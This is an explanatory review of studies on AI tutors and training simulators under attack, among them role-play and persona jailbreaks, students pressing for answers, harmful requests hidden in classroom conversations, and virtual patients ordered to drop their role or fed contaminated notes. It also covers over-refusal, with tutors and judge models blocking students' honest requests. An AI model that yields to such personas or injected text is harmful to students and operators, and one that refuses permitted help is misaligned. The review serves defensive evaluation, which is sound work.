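The safety of EduChat-8B, a small model trained for education, rose from 22% to 28% under role play, but this is weak evidence that the model resists the technique. It was already giving the answer to most unprepared students, so it had little safety to lose. The percentages fit 32 and 41 safe replies out of 147, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Most of the safe replies were in Chinese, which would be of little use to a pupil asking in English, while the replies to successful attacks were in English. The researchers suspect that the model follows instructions poorly and falls back on habits from its mainly Chinese training material. The larger EduChat-32B fell from 89% to 6%.

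### Checking mastery before the model writes

In the researchers' remedy, an ordinary script decides whether to answer, rather than the tutor. A model first breaks the question into one to six steps and matches each step to a concept in the graph. The script then compares those concepts with the student's record. If the record includes them all, the script sends the question to a model that writes a solution. Otherwise, it sends the question to a model that tutors the student on the missing concepts.

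With this check, safety under role play rose from 24% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 74% to 87% for GPT-5. The check also removed much of the over-refusal. With plain questions, every model now gave solutions to all the prepared students. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had previously refused most of them.

The method did not work for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 39% under role play, and Qwen3-8B stayed at about 1%. The researchers attribute the smaller Qwen models' poor results to weak instruction-following. Another reason may be that the attack text still reaches every model in the chain, so a student's message can influence both the list of required concepts and the final reply. The researchers left the text in deliberately so that any improvement couldn't come from filtering the input.

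The check adds a modest cost, raising the average exchange by about 20%, from 943 to 1,135 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and operators pay for). More worryingly, it also made the tutors less safe in ordinary use. GPT-5 nano withheld answers from 93% of unprepared students without the check and 77% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 92%. A likely cause is that the first model sometimes misses a required concept, so the script finds no gap and approves a full solution.

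The check also relies on an accurate student record. *SHAPE* supplies a perfect one that marks each concept as mastered or not. A school would have to estimate mastery from tests and past work, and errors would send answers to the wrong pupils. Linear algebra also suits the method unusually well because its concepts build on one another. The researchers acknowledge that a subject such as philosophy has fewer strict prerequisites to put in a graph.

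*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a programming tutor for two university courses that more strictly separates the decision about how much help to give from the student's message. The tutor has eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete solution. For each reply, ordinary code uses the student's progress record to set the highest level allowed. The code never reads what the student wrote, so a role-play prompt can't raise the limit.

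A student's message could still cause the model that writes the reply to ignore the limit. Another program therefore removes solution code from the output, and a judge model checks risky drafts without being shown the student's message. Early in testing, the tutor kept within the limit on about 77% of turns with scripted students, some of whom demanded code or claimed that a teaching assistant had given permission. Some later failures were subtle. In one, the tutor wrote no code but named the exact symbol the student had got wrong.

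After several rounds of fixes, the tutor stayed within the limit every time. But each round had only about two dozen turns, and even with no failures in 24 turns, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The developer also used the same scripts to fix the system and to test it, and the paper gives no separate result for role play.

### Students who keep asking

*SHAPE* sends a single message, so it doesn't test how a tutor responds when a pupil argues. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, also from April 2026, tests tutors over whole conversations. Each tutor had the final answer to a school-level word problem and instructions never to reveal it, whatever the student already knew. The main test used 240 problems.

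The researchers found it difficult to simulate a convincing cheating student. They first told a seven-billion-parameter model to pressure the tutor into giving the answer, but in 61% to 75% of conversations with the three main tutor models, it used the tutor's hints to solve the problem itself. Those tutors leaked the answer only 4% to 14% of the time, largely because the student had already solved the problem. A benchmark that relied on this student would have made the tutors look much safer than they were.

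The researchers then trained the student model on example attacks, and it mostly stopped doing the maths. They also tried a defence in which the tutor writes a plan for guiding the student before replying.

| Tutor model | Leakage: prompted student | Leakage: trained student | Leakage: trained student, tutor plans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 82% | 38% |
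| Qwen2.5 32B | 4% | 70% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | not reported | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 4.58% | not reported |

Size alone didn't help, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked answers more often than the 32-billion one. Training for tutoring didn't help either, since three models trained as tutors leaked answers in 70% to 83% of conversations with the same student.

GPT-5 was the exception, leaking the answer in 11 of the 240 conversations (4.58%). It also sometimes gave hints that were far too generous, such as placing a whole-number answer between 9 and 11. The researchers didn't count these hints as leakage because GPT-5 didn't state the answer in them. They would probably count under the broader definition, which includes hints that leave the learner no key step to work out.

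None of the six kinds of attack in this study asked the tutor to play a role. The closest was contextual manipulation, in which the student invents a reason the tutor must reveal the answer, such as a made-up finding about how students learn. It was also the most effective attack when the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, with an average leakage of 74% across six tutor models. Directly demanding the answer averaged 50%, and emotional threats averaged 47%.

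The gap was much wider for some models. Qwen2.5 32B leaked the answer in 6% of conversations when the student just demanded it and in 71% when the student invented a context. This is good evidence that a false setting can matter even without a persona. It is weaker evidence about role play, because an invented context gives the tutor a reason to answer, whereas a persona changes who is supposed to be speaking.

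GPT-5 gave answers to about 26% of unprepared students under *SHAPE*'s role play but leaked them in fewer than 5% of these longer conversations. These figures don't establish that role play works better than persistence, because the tutors had different rules. *SHAPE*'s tutor was allowed to answer some students, so an attacker could try to pass for one of them, while the other tutor was not allowed to give answers to anyone. The subject and the attacker also differed. A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same tutor with the same rule.

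The planning defence also worked less well outside maths. With Qwen2.5 7B as the tutor, it cut leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions but only from 88% to 41% on programming tasks. On these tasks, the tutor often began with guidance, moved on to fragments of code and then joined them into a working solution. The study didn't measure the hints' quality, so it doesn't show whether the better-protected tutors still taught well.

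Its measurement of leakage in maths may also have missed answers spelled out in words, because a filter first looked for the digits of the answer and only the replies it flagged went to a judge model. The judge agreed well with human annotators about tutors' replies, but the researchers checked this on only 30 examples. *SHAPE* combined a GPT-5 judge with manual checks, which reduces the same risk but does not remove it.

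### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have tested newer models as tutors, but have mostly measured other things. *StudentBench* (2026) includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, and measures how much students learn when preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant on finding mistakes and giving guidance. Neither result shows whether a model would withhold an answer from a student who wants it. *SIT-Eval*, a tutoring benchmark from October 2026, still uses GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

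The closest test of a slightly newer model measures whether tutors agree with students' mistakes. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) had simulated students defend a misconception to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The students invoked an advanced theory that didn't apply, cited their notes, or asked the tutor not to say they were wrong. Claude often gave in to the misplaced theory. GPT-5.2 resisted that better but was more likely to give in when students appealed to authority or sympathy. This suggests that a model's resistance to one kind of pressure poorly predicts its resistance to another, so GPT-5's relatively good results on withholding answers may not carry over to its successors or to other role-play prompts.

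Real pupils could also behave differently from any of these simulations. *EduWild* (2026), which collects real conversations with chatbots that teachers configured, cites research showing that simulated students differ substantially from real learners. A trained attacker is probably more persistent than most pupils, but a pupil who finds a prompt that works can share it with the whole class.

### When withholding is the wrong choice

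*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* summarises the best evidence for withholding answers, a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice than students who had never had one, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students instead of giving them answers kept the practice gain and removed the exam loss. The case for the restriction is therefore mainly that it prevents harm, since the summary reports no exam advantage over having no chatbot.

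Withholding answers can also waste a student's time. *SHAPE* gives the examples of a student checking a result, or skipping a routine calculation to concentrate on something harder. Leading that student through questions about material they already know is bad teaching, even though a simple leakage test would score it as a success.

Withholding answers can also frustrate students. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM. One tutor reported overriding its questions because students "just got frustrated" and lost interest. Even so, students who had received help from LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The tutors' interventions suggest that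 guiding questions work best when someone notices that a student has had enough of them.

The developer of the programming tutor counts blocking an honest request as a failure, because frustrated students can go back to an ordinary chatbot. At the start of testing, the judge model rejected 43% of replies to honest requests for help. Some of those replies had exceeded the limit, but the limit was too low for a student who understood the idea and needed help finding a bug.

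The programming tutor and *SHAPE* differ on which students should get more help. *SHAPE* allows a direct answer once a student has mastered the material, on the grounds that more practice would be wasted. The programming tutor gives stronger students less help because its developer expects them to learn by struggling, and it shows nobody a full solution unless the instructor permits it. A direct answer to a well-prepared student would therefore be correct under *SHAPE* but would be a leak in the programming tutor.

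*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined 94 prompts that teachers had written for classroom chatbots and found that only about a fifth told the chatbot not to give direct answers. Some teachers may have thought the instruction unnecessary because they knew the system prompt already made the chatbot a tutor by default.

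## Chatbots given a teacher's role

In *SHAPE*, the tutor's instructions were sound and the pressure came from the student's message, but a chatbot's instructions can also be the problem. A teacher who sets up a classroom chatbot may give it a character, and a careless description of that character can give the model a reason to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, tested 14 models with characters of this kind.

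### Personas with a mistaken belief

Each of the benchmark's 801 adversarial prompts has two parts. The first, a teacher prompt, gives the model a profession and a well-meant but mistaken belief. In the second, a student asks for something that the belief seems to justify. In one example, the model plays a pharmacology researcher who sees drugs purely as chemistry, and the student asks about drugs on behalf of a character in a novel. Some of the "teachers", like this one, are experts in other professions.

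Most of the prompts (676) cover four areas of general harm: arts and psychology, health, technology and security, and politics and ideology. For each area, language models produced 13 personas and 13 requests from a few human-written examples. The researchers paired every persona with every request, giving 169 prompts per area. The other 125 prompts concern academic misconduct, with 25 each for ghostwritten essays, complete homework solutions, invented data, cheating during a live exam, and disguising plagiarism. Reviewers with expertise in teaching and safety checked and revised the prompts.

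The benchmark looks larger than it is because its 676 general prompts are only 52 requests, each paired with 13 personas. A request that a model answers under every persona counts as 13 successes. The pairing could also have shown whether success depends more on the persona or on the request, but Jiang and colleagues report results only by model and area.

### Scoring 11,214 replies

Each model answered each prompt once, which produced 11,214 replies. A reply counted as a successful attack if it gave substantial help with the harmful or dishonest request, even if it opened with a refusal.

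The researchers scored the replies with a judge model, which they chose by comparing models' labels with those of outside experts. At least two experts independently labelled each of 200 replies, then settled disagreements in meetings. DeepSeek-V3 matched their labels best. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for whether a reply was harmful and 0.87 for the quality of a refusal. If half of the replies were harmful, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the model and the experts agreed on about 94% of the 200.

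DeepSeek-V3 then judged every reply nine times, and the majority verdict was used. This reduces the effect of occasional errors but not consistent ones, since a model that misjudges a certain kind of reply will probably do so every time. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the 14 models tested, so it graded its own replies. It gave itself the worst result, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its own favour.

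### Which models gave in

| Model | Attack success | Refusals that teach, as a share of all replies | Refusals that teach, as a share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 14.5% | 80% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 79.0% | 21.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 75.2% | 24.5% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 70.0% | 29.5% | 99% |
| EduChat-R1 | 70.0% | 28.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 68.4% | 21.2% | 68% |
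| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 63.8% | 31.2% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-70B | 63.2% | 33.2% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 62.7% | 37.1% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 60.4% | 39.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4% | 40.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.2% | 42.2% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 41.9% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.0% | 64.5% | 89% |

The last column comes from dividing the published figures. Jiang and colleagues put five models in a high-risk group above 70%, although two of these round to exactly 70.0%. Eight fall between 40% and 70%, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below 40%. (A caption in the appendix instead names Qwen2.5-72B as the safest model, at 17.2%, which contradicts both the full results and the main text.)

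EduChat-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model for education, did no better than general models of the same size. Its result of 70.0% was between the two results for Qwen3-32B.

A model's teaching skill was also a poor predictor of its safety, so a school that chooses a chatbot for its teaching still has to test its safety separately. The other half of EduGuardBench is 2,636 multiple-choice questions about how to respond to a student. A model scores 1 for choosing every ideal response, 0.5 for choosing only some, and 0 if it includes a bad one. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.73, the best score among models without reasoning, yet it was the easiest to jailbreak. Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest teaching score, 0.56, but only two models resisted the attacks better.

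### The rise and fall with size

With reasoning on, attacks on Qwen3 models succeeded 60.4% of the time at 8 billion parameters, 75.2% at 32 billion and 70.0% at 235 billion. With reasoning off, the rates were 62.7%, 68.4% and 63.8%. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern a scaling paradox and suggest that mid-sized models have an unstable balance between capability and safety.

The rise with reasoning on is large enough to take seriously, but the fall is less certain. If all 801 prompts were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about two points, so a fall of five points would be moderately strong evidence. The repeated requests weaken that evidence. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish a general rule, and the other models don't follow one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both have 671 billion parameters but are 22 points apart, and the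 second most vulnerable model has only 9 billion.

The figures show that a bigger model is not necessarily safer. The tests of answer leakage suggested the same.

Reasoning didn't reliably help either. It raised attack success by 6 to 7 points in the two larger Qwen3 models and lowered it by about 2 in the smallest. Jiang and colleagues recommend reasoning models for creative and emotional tasks because those models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the jailbreak results are not evidence that they are harder to misuse.

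### Why academic misconduct is the weak spot

Jiang and colleagues report that models complied most often with requests for academic misconduct, followed by requests in arts and psychology. In the main text, they call the differences between areas statistically significant, but an appendix caption reports no significant difference (p = 0.77).

A newer benchmark makes the finding more credible. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on 2,639 scenarios from school education. Each scenario combines a way that students or teachers use chatbots, a topic (usually from the curriculum) and a risk. An attacker model writes requests that pursue the risky aim without stating it. Attacks involving student misconduct succeeded 80.3% of the time, the highest rate of any category, compared with 33.3% for harmful content and 16.8% for privacy. Models directly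 refused about 1% of the misconduct requests.

That 80.3% partly measures ordinary helpfulness. A pupil who plans to hand in a chatbot's essay can send the same message as one who wants an example to study, and a model can't distinguish them from the message alone. Complying is harder to justify in EduGuardBench, where the student openly asks for help with cheating.

Writing a student's essay in character is a different failure from giving out dangerous information. Developers' rules should override any persona that an operator writes, so a model that gives dangerous drug advice because its character believes in openness breaks those rules. But the operator mostly decides whether a chatbot may write a complete essay. If the operator sets up a character who believes in doing students' work for them, a model that complies is arguably following its instructions, and the school should fix the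 character first.

General safety tools also often miss academic misconduct. Park and colleagues tested existing defences on a sample of 260 scenarios. The most effective, a classifier called Qwen3Guard, cut the success rate of attacks involving bias or hate speech from 28.1% to 0.9%. For academic misconduct, which includes misconduct by teachers such as leaking an exam, the rate fell only from 53.8% to 39.9%. A classifier trained to recognise hate speech is unlikely to flag a well-written history essay.

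### Refusals that teach

EduGuardBench also grades every harmless reply as one of three kinds of refusal. Suppose a student asks for invented interviews to use in a sociology paper. In an educational refusal, the chatbot declines, explains that made-up data would invalidate the findings, and may suggest discussing other research methods with a supervisor. In a standard refusal, it just says that it can't produce false data. In a flimsy refusal, it apologises at length or hints at a way around the rule, for example by suggesting that the student ask for a hypothetical case.

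Jiang and colleagues found that safer models gave more educational refusals, a pattern they call the Educational Transformation Effect. Educational refusals made up 64.5% of all replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.5% from DeepSeek-V3. However, DeepSeek-V3 refused only 18% of requests, so its rate could not have exceeded 18%.

Among refusals alone, the gap is much smaller, with 89% of Claude's and 80% of DeepSeek-V3's being educational. GLM-Z1-9B was the second most vulnerable model, yet all its refusals were educational, while GPT-4o, the second safest, had one of the lowest shares, at 73%. Most of the reported correlation of −0.77 between attack success and educational refusals arises because attack success and the three kinds of refusal add up to 100%. Safer models refused more often, but the results don't show that their refusals were more likely to be educational.

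Jiang and colleagues also found that Chinese models mostly either gave in or refused with an explanation, while Western models gave a wider mix of refusals. They suggest that this may reflect different safety philosophies. A simpler possibility is that the difference comes from whether reasoning is on. In their results, Qwen3-32B gave standard refusals 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and 9.2% with it off, so one Chinese model produced both patterns.

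When a chatbot refuses a student's request, an explanation is still useful, particularly if the student doesn't understand why inventing data is wrong. But the grade covers only the text of the reply, and nobody measured whether students learned from it. The adversarial prompts also include no legitimate requests, so a chatbot that lectured every student about ethics, including one with an honest question about drug safety, would get a perfect score. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) introduced a dataset that pairs safe and unsafe instructions from five areas of education, which can also be used to measure over-refusal.

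Park and colleagues grade each reply as a direct refusal, a safe answer that redirects the user, a risky answer with a warning, or a risky answer without one, and they count the last two as successful attacks. EduGuardBench combines some of these replies. It has no separate grade for a chatbot that helps a student plan an essay without refusing to write it, although this may be the best reply a tutor could give. Separating redirection from refusal matters when comparing models, since GPT-5.6-Luna tended to redirect users, while Gemma 4 12B, the next safest model, relied more on refusing outright.

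### How much the persona contributes

Requests made with a teacher persona had a success rate of 81.6%, but neither the main paper nor its appendix reports a run without the persona. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of these requests the models would have answered anyway, and therefore whether the persona broke their safety training.

The teacher persona could plausibly have a large effect on requests involving general harms, since persona jailbreaks worked well in the Assistant Axis experiments, though those used more sinister characters. But many of EduGuardBench's student requests also use a second frame, such as a novel or a research project, and might succeed without any persona. Chatbots might often comply with homework requests even without a frame.

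Testing each student request without its persona would supply the missing comparison and add less than a quarter to the number of replies, since the benchmark contains at most 177 different requests (52 for general harms and 125 for misconduct). A further run with an ordinary teacher persona would show whether the role or the mistaken belief causes the damage.

On Park and colleagues' sample of 260 scenarios, telling models that they were educational assistants lowered attack success from 41.8% to 37.9%. Adding explicit safety instructions lowered it to 29.5%, and adding a list of educational risks lowered it to 23.0%. An ordinary teaching role seems to make models slightly safer, which suggests that the beliefs in EduGuardBench's personas weaken safety more than the job title does. This evidence is weak and indirect because the two benchmarks used different requests and mostly different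 models.

EduGuardBench keeps the teacher prompt separate from the student's request, so the closest real situation is a chatbot that someone has configured badly or maliciously. A teacher might accidentally write an overly permissive character, or a stranger might publish a "study helper" deliberately built without limits. A pupil using a school's chatbot normally can't edit its system prompt and would have to introduce the character in an ordinary message.

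A persona may be less effective in that position, as Wei and colleagues found with GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues don't specify which position they used, so it is unclear how far their success rates apply to pupils.

The personas are probably also worse than most teachers would write, since the researchers gave each one a belief that would justify answering. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable stress test of a configuration, but a poor estimate of how often real classroom chatbots fail. In the conference version, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may not capture real exchanges between students and teachers, and that they haven't checked the findings in real schools. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't show which current model to buy.

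### Harmful requests inside classroom conversations

Pupils can also hide a request inside what looks like schoolwork, without giving the chatbot a persona. In *Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases*, Charles, Curry and Charles (2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both already old models by then. They ran 500 trials of simulated conversations, each three or four turns long. In one kind of conversation, a confused child asks increasingly risky questions about right and wrong. In the other, a student asks for risky material as satire, metaphor or fiction.

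| Risk level of the prompts | Trials | Got past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 | 0% |
| Medium | 150 | 15% |
| High | 154 | 46% |

These totals combine both models and both kinds of conversation. Charles and colleagues round the high-risk figure to 50% in the text of the paper. They suggest that GPT-4's better grasp of nuance made it more vulnerable, but in the high-risk trials it failed 47% of the time and GPT-3.5 failed 45%. They found no statistically significant difference between the combinations of model and conversation type (p = 0.93).

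The study didn't test the same requests without the classroom setting, so it can't show that the setting caused the failures. Some of the failures are also questionable. In one published example, a child making a safety poster asks what not to mix in a laboratory, and GPT-4 warns about two household cleaning products, much as the labels on the bottles do. In another, the supposedly unsafe output is the opening of a satirical story about an imaginary dictatorship. If many of the other failures were like these, the 46% figure reflects how the outputs were scored more than the danger to children.

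The study's more durable suggestion is that safeguards should track the whole conversation, because each message can look innocent on its own. Park and colleagues' results on newer models support this. Their attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time with a single message, 38.3% with a prepared series of messages and 53.6% when the attacker adapted to the replies. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate rose from 7.3% with a single message to 16.6% with an adaptive attacker. Part of the increase arises because one bad reply is enough to count a conversation as a success, so longer conversations offer more chances. But the adaptive attacker had at most five turns, while the prepared conversations had at least five, so extra chances are unlikely to explain why the adaptive attacker succeeded more often than the prepared messages.

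Charles and colleagues also proposed a detection tool, TrojanPromptGuard, that would sit between the pupil and the model. It would classify the writer as a student, a teacher or an attacker, track whether the conversation is drifting towards a dangerous subject, and check for suspicious phrases. It would combine these signals into a risk score, block or flag messages above a threshold, and show the results to the teacher. They left the tool's evaluation, including its rate of false alarms, for future work. That rate could be high, because one of the suspicious phrases is "what not to do", which a pupil might also use in an honest question about laboratory safety.

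*CodeGuard* took a similar idea further for computing courses, collecting 8,000 prompts and training a small model to detect unsafe ones. The model scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed unsafe prompts and false alarms. The system reduced harmful or rule-breaking code by 30% to 65% without making the chatbot worse at legitimate coursework. Detecting unsafe prompts would probably be harder in general classroom use, where children might ask about much more than programming exercises.

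## Patients, clients and workplaces simulated for training

A training simulator is built to role-play. Its operator has to worry about trainees who get the chatbot to drop its character, or who use the character to get something the exercise is meant to withhold.

### Who writes the role and what it withholds

*Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) describes VirCo, a virtual client that lets trainee counsellors practise online counselling in German. Specialists wrote its seven characters, drawing on documented email counselling and public forum posts. One character, Lina, has just given up cannabis and lives with her husband, who still uses it. The trainer assigns a character for compulsory exercises and lets trainees choose one for voluntary exercises. Trainees can type anything as the counsellor, and the model must keep answering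 as the client.

A virtual patient for medical interviews must also withhold the diagnosis, because the trainee is meant to work it out, just as a student is meant to work out a maths solution. Harada (2026), in *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, tested one for Japanese trainees. Each case lists facts that the patient should give when asked, such as when the symptoms began, and items it must not reveal, such as the diagnosis and test results. The patient must not give medical advice either.

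Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MedEasy*, describe a system that enforces part of this restriction outside the conversation. One model matches each question to a list of clinical topics, and another words the patient's reply using the case notes for those topics. Examination and test results appear only after the trainee chooses to examine the patient or order the test. This should make it harder to extract results by arguing with the patient, but the study looked at how 12 medical students used the system and did not test attacks. Gao and colleagues also point out that when a simulated patient says something odd, trainees may not know whether the problem lies in the case, the software or their own reasoning.

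Other products let teachers or students decide more of the role. The platform in *Teaching opportunities for anamnesis interviews through AI based teaching role plays* lets educators design the chatbots. *Role-playing*, a prompt published by the University of Florida's UFIT CITT, has the user choose both the chatbot's role and their own, if the roles serve an educational or professional purpose.

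### A virtual client under odd and hostile messages

Rudolph and colleagues tested VirCo on 164 conversations, each ending with a counsellor's message for the model to answer. In 65, the message tested whether the client matched its character description, and in 45 whether it remembered the conversation. The other 54 were "prompt attacks", although they were meant to imitate problems from real conversations.

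Some of these 54 messages asked general-knowledge questions, such as which river is the world's longest. Others were rude, gave unethical advice or were far too long. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite existing conversations in formal, poetic or very colloquial language, and corrupt others by scrambling letters, words or meaning. None of the published examples includes an instruction to the model to drop its role, so the results show more about how it handles clumsy or unpleasant trainees than about how it handles determined attackers.

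Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote the replies. Three human raters and GPT-4 judged whether each reply fitted the conversation and whether the character would have written it. They could also choose a middle rating, which the table leaves out.

| Rater | Fits the conversation | Does not fit | In character | Out of character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 85.4% | 2.4% | 87.8% | 1.2% |
| Human 2 | 95.1% | 2.4% | 90.2% | 2.4% |
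| Human 3 | 88.4% | 7.9% | 80.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 30.5% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

These figures combine replies to attacks with replies to ordinary messages, but they still limit how many attacks could have pushed the client out of character. The strictest human rater judged 14 of the 164 replies (8.5%) to be out of character. Even if all 14 were replies to attacks, the client stayed at least roughly in character in 40 of its 54 replies to attacks.

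GPT-4 was a poor judge of the attacks. Over 65% of the replies it called out of character came from the attack cases, and it mostly criticised the counsellor in its explanations. If a counsellor gave unethical advice, GPT-4 marked the client down for it. In an earlier test without attacks, GPT-4 and the human raters had largely agreed that more than 89% of replies were good. A judge model that researchers have checked only on ordinary conversations can therefore mislead them badly when it rates conversations with attacks.

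The humans weren't perfectly reliable either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.46 for fit with the conversation and 0.28 for character. They mostly agreed on which replies were good but disagreed about the weak ones.

The simulated clients lacked emotion more often than they left their role. In one case, the counsellor told the client to get out of the chat if counselling didn't help, and the client politely thanked the counsellor for the help. That reply is barely in character, and a trainee who has been so rude needs to see that the remark was hurtful.

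In a separate comparison, three raters sorted and ranked replies from eight versions of four open models. Vicuna-13B did best, with an average rank of about 2. Two German-language models with 8 billion parameters followed, and a model with 1.5 billion came last. Compressing the 8-billion-parameter models to run on cheaper hardware made little difference, which helps colleges that want to run their own simulator. The comparison included no leading commercial model. Each test ended after one reply, and Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the models might stay in role less well over several hostile turns.

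### A virtual patient told to be someone else

Harada tested explicit orders to abandon the role on a simulated patient, which ran on GPT-4o mini and answered ten fixed questions about one of five invented cases. In one condition, the learner's message also told the model to stop being the patient or to reveal the diagnosis. In another, a similar instruction appeared in a reference note attached to the message, as if the software had fetched it from a case file. Each condition had 100 interviews.

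The main score measures how well the patient's answers match the case:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the share of expected facts that the patient gave, and P is the share of the patient's statements that were correct. A patient who gives half of the expected facts and gets nothing wrong has an R of 0.5 and a P of 1, which gives a score of about 0.67.

| Learner's message | Match with the case | Forbidden disclosures per interview |
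|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.947 | 0.60 |
| Question with typing errors | 0.941 | 0.64 |
| Question plus order to change role | 0.098 | 0.03 |
| The same, after a filter | 0.945 | 0.61 |
| Question plus contaminated note | 0.946 | 0.60 |

Ordering the simulated patient to change role ruined the interview, but it was a worse way to get the diagnosis than asking ordinary questions. Forbidden disclosures fell from 60 per hundred interviews with ordinary questions to 3 per hundred with the order. Without the ordinary interviews as a baseline, nobody would have known that the patient was already disclosing hidden information.

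The results show less clearly what the simulated patient did instead. The automatic scoring recorded no refusals, requests for clarification or departures from the role in any condition. But a patient who gives almost none of her medical history isn't playing the part in any useful sense. The scoring used fixed rules that probably missed whatever the model was saying, so the absence of recorded departures is weak evidence that the model stayed in the role.

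The filter cut each message off at the first suspicious phrase and kept the clinical question before it. This let the interview continue but didn't prevent the leaks, which came from ordinary questions. The test was also easy because the filter looked for nearly the same phrases as the attack used. A trainee who politely asked the patient to pretend to be her own doctor might get past it.

Harada's earlier preprint, *Balancing Safety and Educational Availability in a Large Language Model-Based Virtual Patient* (2026), reported almost the opposite. With the same model and again five cases, the instruction in the learner's message did not lower the score, which was 0.927 compared with 0.901 for ordinary questions. The contaminated note cut the score to 0.489. The scoring detected no forbidden disclosures.

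The most obvious difference is that the preprint sent the model all ten questions in a single request, while the later study sent them one at a time in one continuing conversation. If that choice can reverse the result, an operator can't tell from either study which route is more dangerous for its own product, and would have to test the simulator in the form that trainees use.

### Real students at Wharton

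These experiments used prepared messages. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Meincke and Carton, 2024) describes what real students did with a simulation at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Each student plays a senior manager at a fictional car company that is moving into self-driving delivery vehicles. The main task is to write a vision statement for the company, and simulated employees react to it.

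The designers wrote the employees' reactions in advance, although the employees look like the chatbot's characters. The language model's prompt casts it as a teacher who marks how concrete the statement is from 0 to 100. The software uses this mark to choose a reaction, and students never see the model's words. If the model returned something other than a number, the software would fall back on an older method that scores individual words. In an example from Meincke and Carton, the model gave 0 to a statement that demanded the maximum score.

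They report that more than a thousand students have used the simulation and that none tried to break it. They read the students' written answers after each run, so they had a reasonable chance of noticing an attempt. With none among 1,000 students, the true rate of attempts under similar conditions is probably below 0.3%.

Meincke and Carton expected little abuse for several reasons. Breaking a system is less fun when users can't see its output, and they have to restart the simulation and work back to a text box for each new attempt. Students may also have assumed that staff could identify them, although the software had only the names they typed in.

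Meincke and Carton also argue that students want to excel and so have no wish to break the system. This is less convincing, because a student who wants a high score has an obvious reason to trick the model that awards it. The simulation also didn't count towards a grade, which may matter more. They accept that a simulation left open at all hours, or freely available online, could attract more abuse.

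There is very little evidence about jailbreaks in deployed training simulators, and none of these studies documents a successful jailbreak by a trainee. *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* recorded 826 questions and answers from 28 medical students, but its purpose was to check whether the answers were plausible and followed the script. It is also hard to generalize from Wharton's experience to a virtual patient, because the trainee can see every word the virtual patient says.

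Cases are easier to find in other industries than in training. Meincke and Carton cite news reports of company chatbots that users tricked into offering generous discounts and recommending competitors. Similar reports from training are lacking, but attacks there may not be rare, because a trainee who gets the diagnosis out of a virtual patient has good reason not to tell anyone.

### Leaving the role, and failing to leave it

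Suppose physiotherapy students are interviewing Mr Hill, a virtual patient with a sprained ankle. The system prompt tells the model to stay in character and not to name the injury.

Ben is bored, so he types that the exercise is over and asks what is wrong with Mr Hill. The model drops the character, identifies a sprain and provides a treatment plan, so Ben skips the part he was supposed to learn.

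Amira has twisted her own ankle on the stairs. She types that she has to stop because she can't put any weight on her foot, and asks whether she should get it checked. Still playing Mr Hill, the model replies that he knows just how she feels and that his has been throbbing since Saturday. The reply is in character but doesn't help her. If Amira had written that she was in despair, a similar reply could have done real harm.

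A failure like Ben's can happen without an attack. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) cites earlier work in which virtual patients often went back to acting like assistants, especially when students gave them few clinical cues. Qwen's broker persona faded in a similar way in the Assistant Axis experiments.

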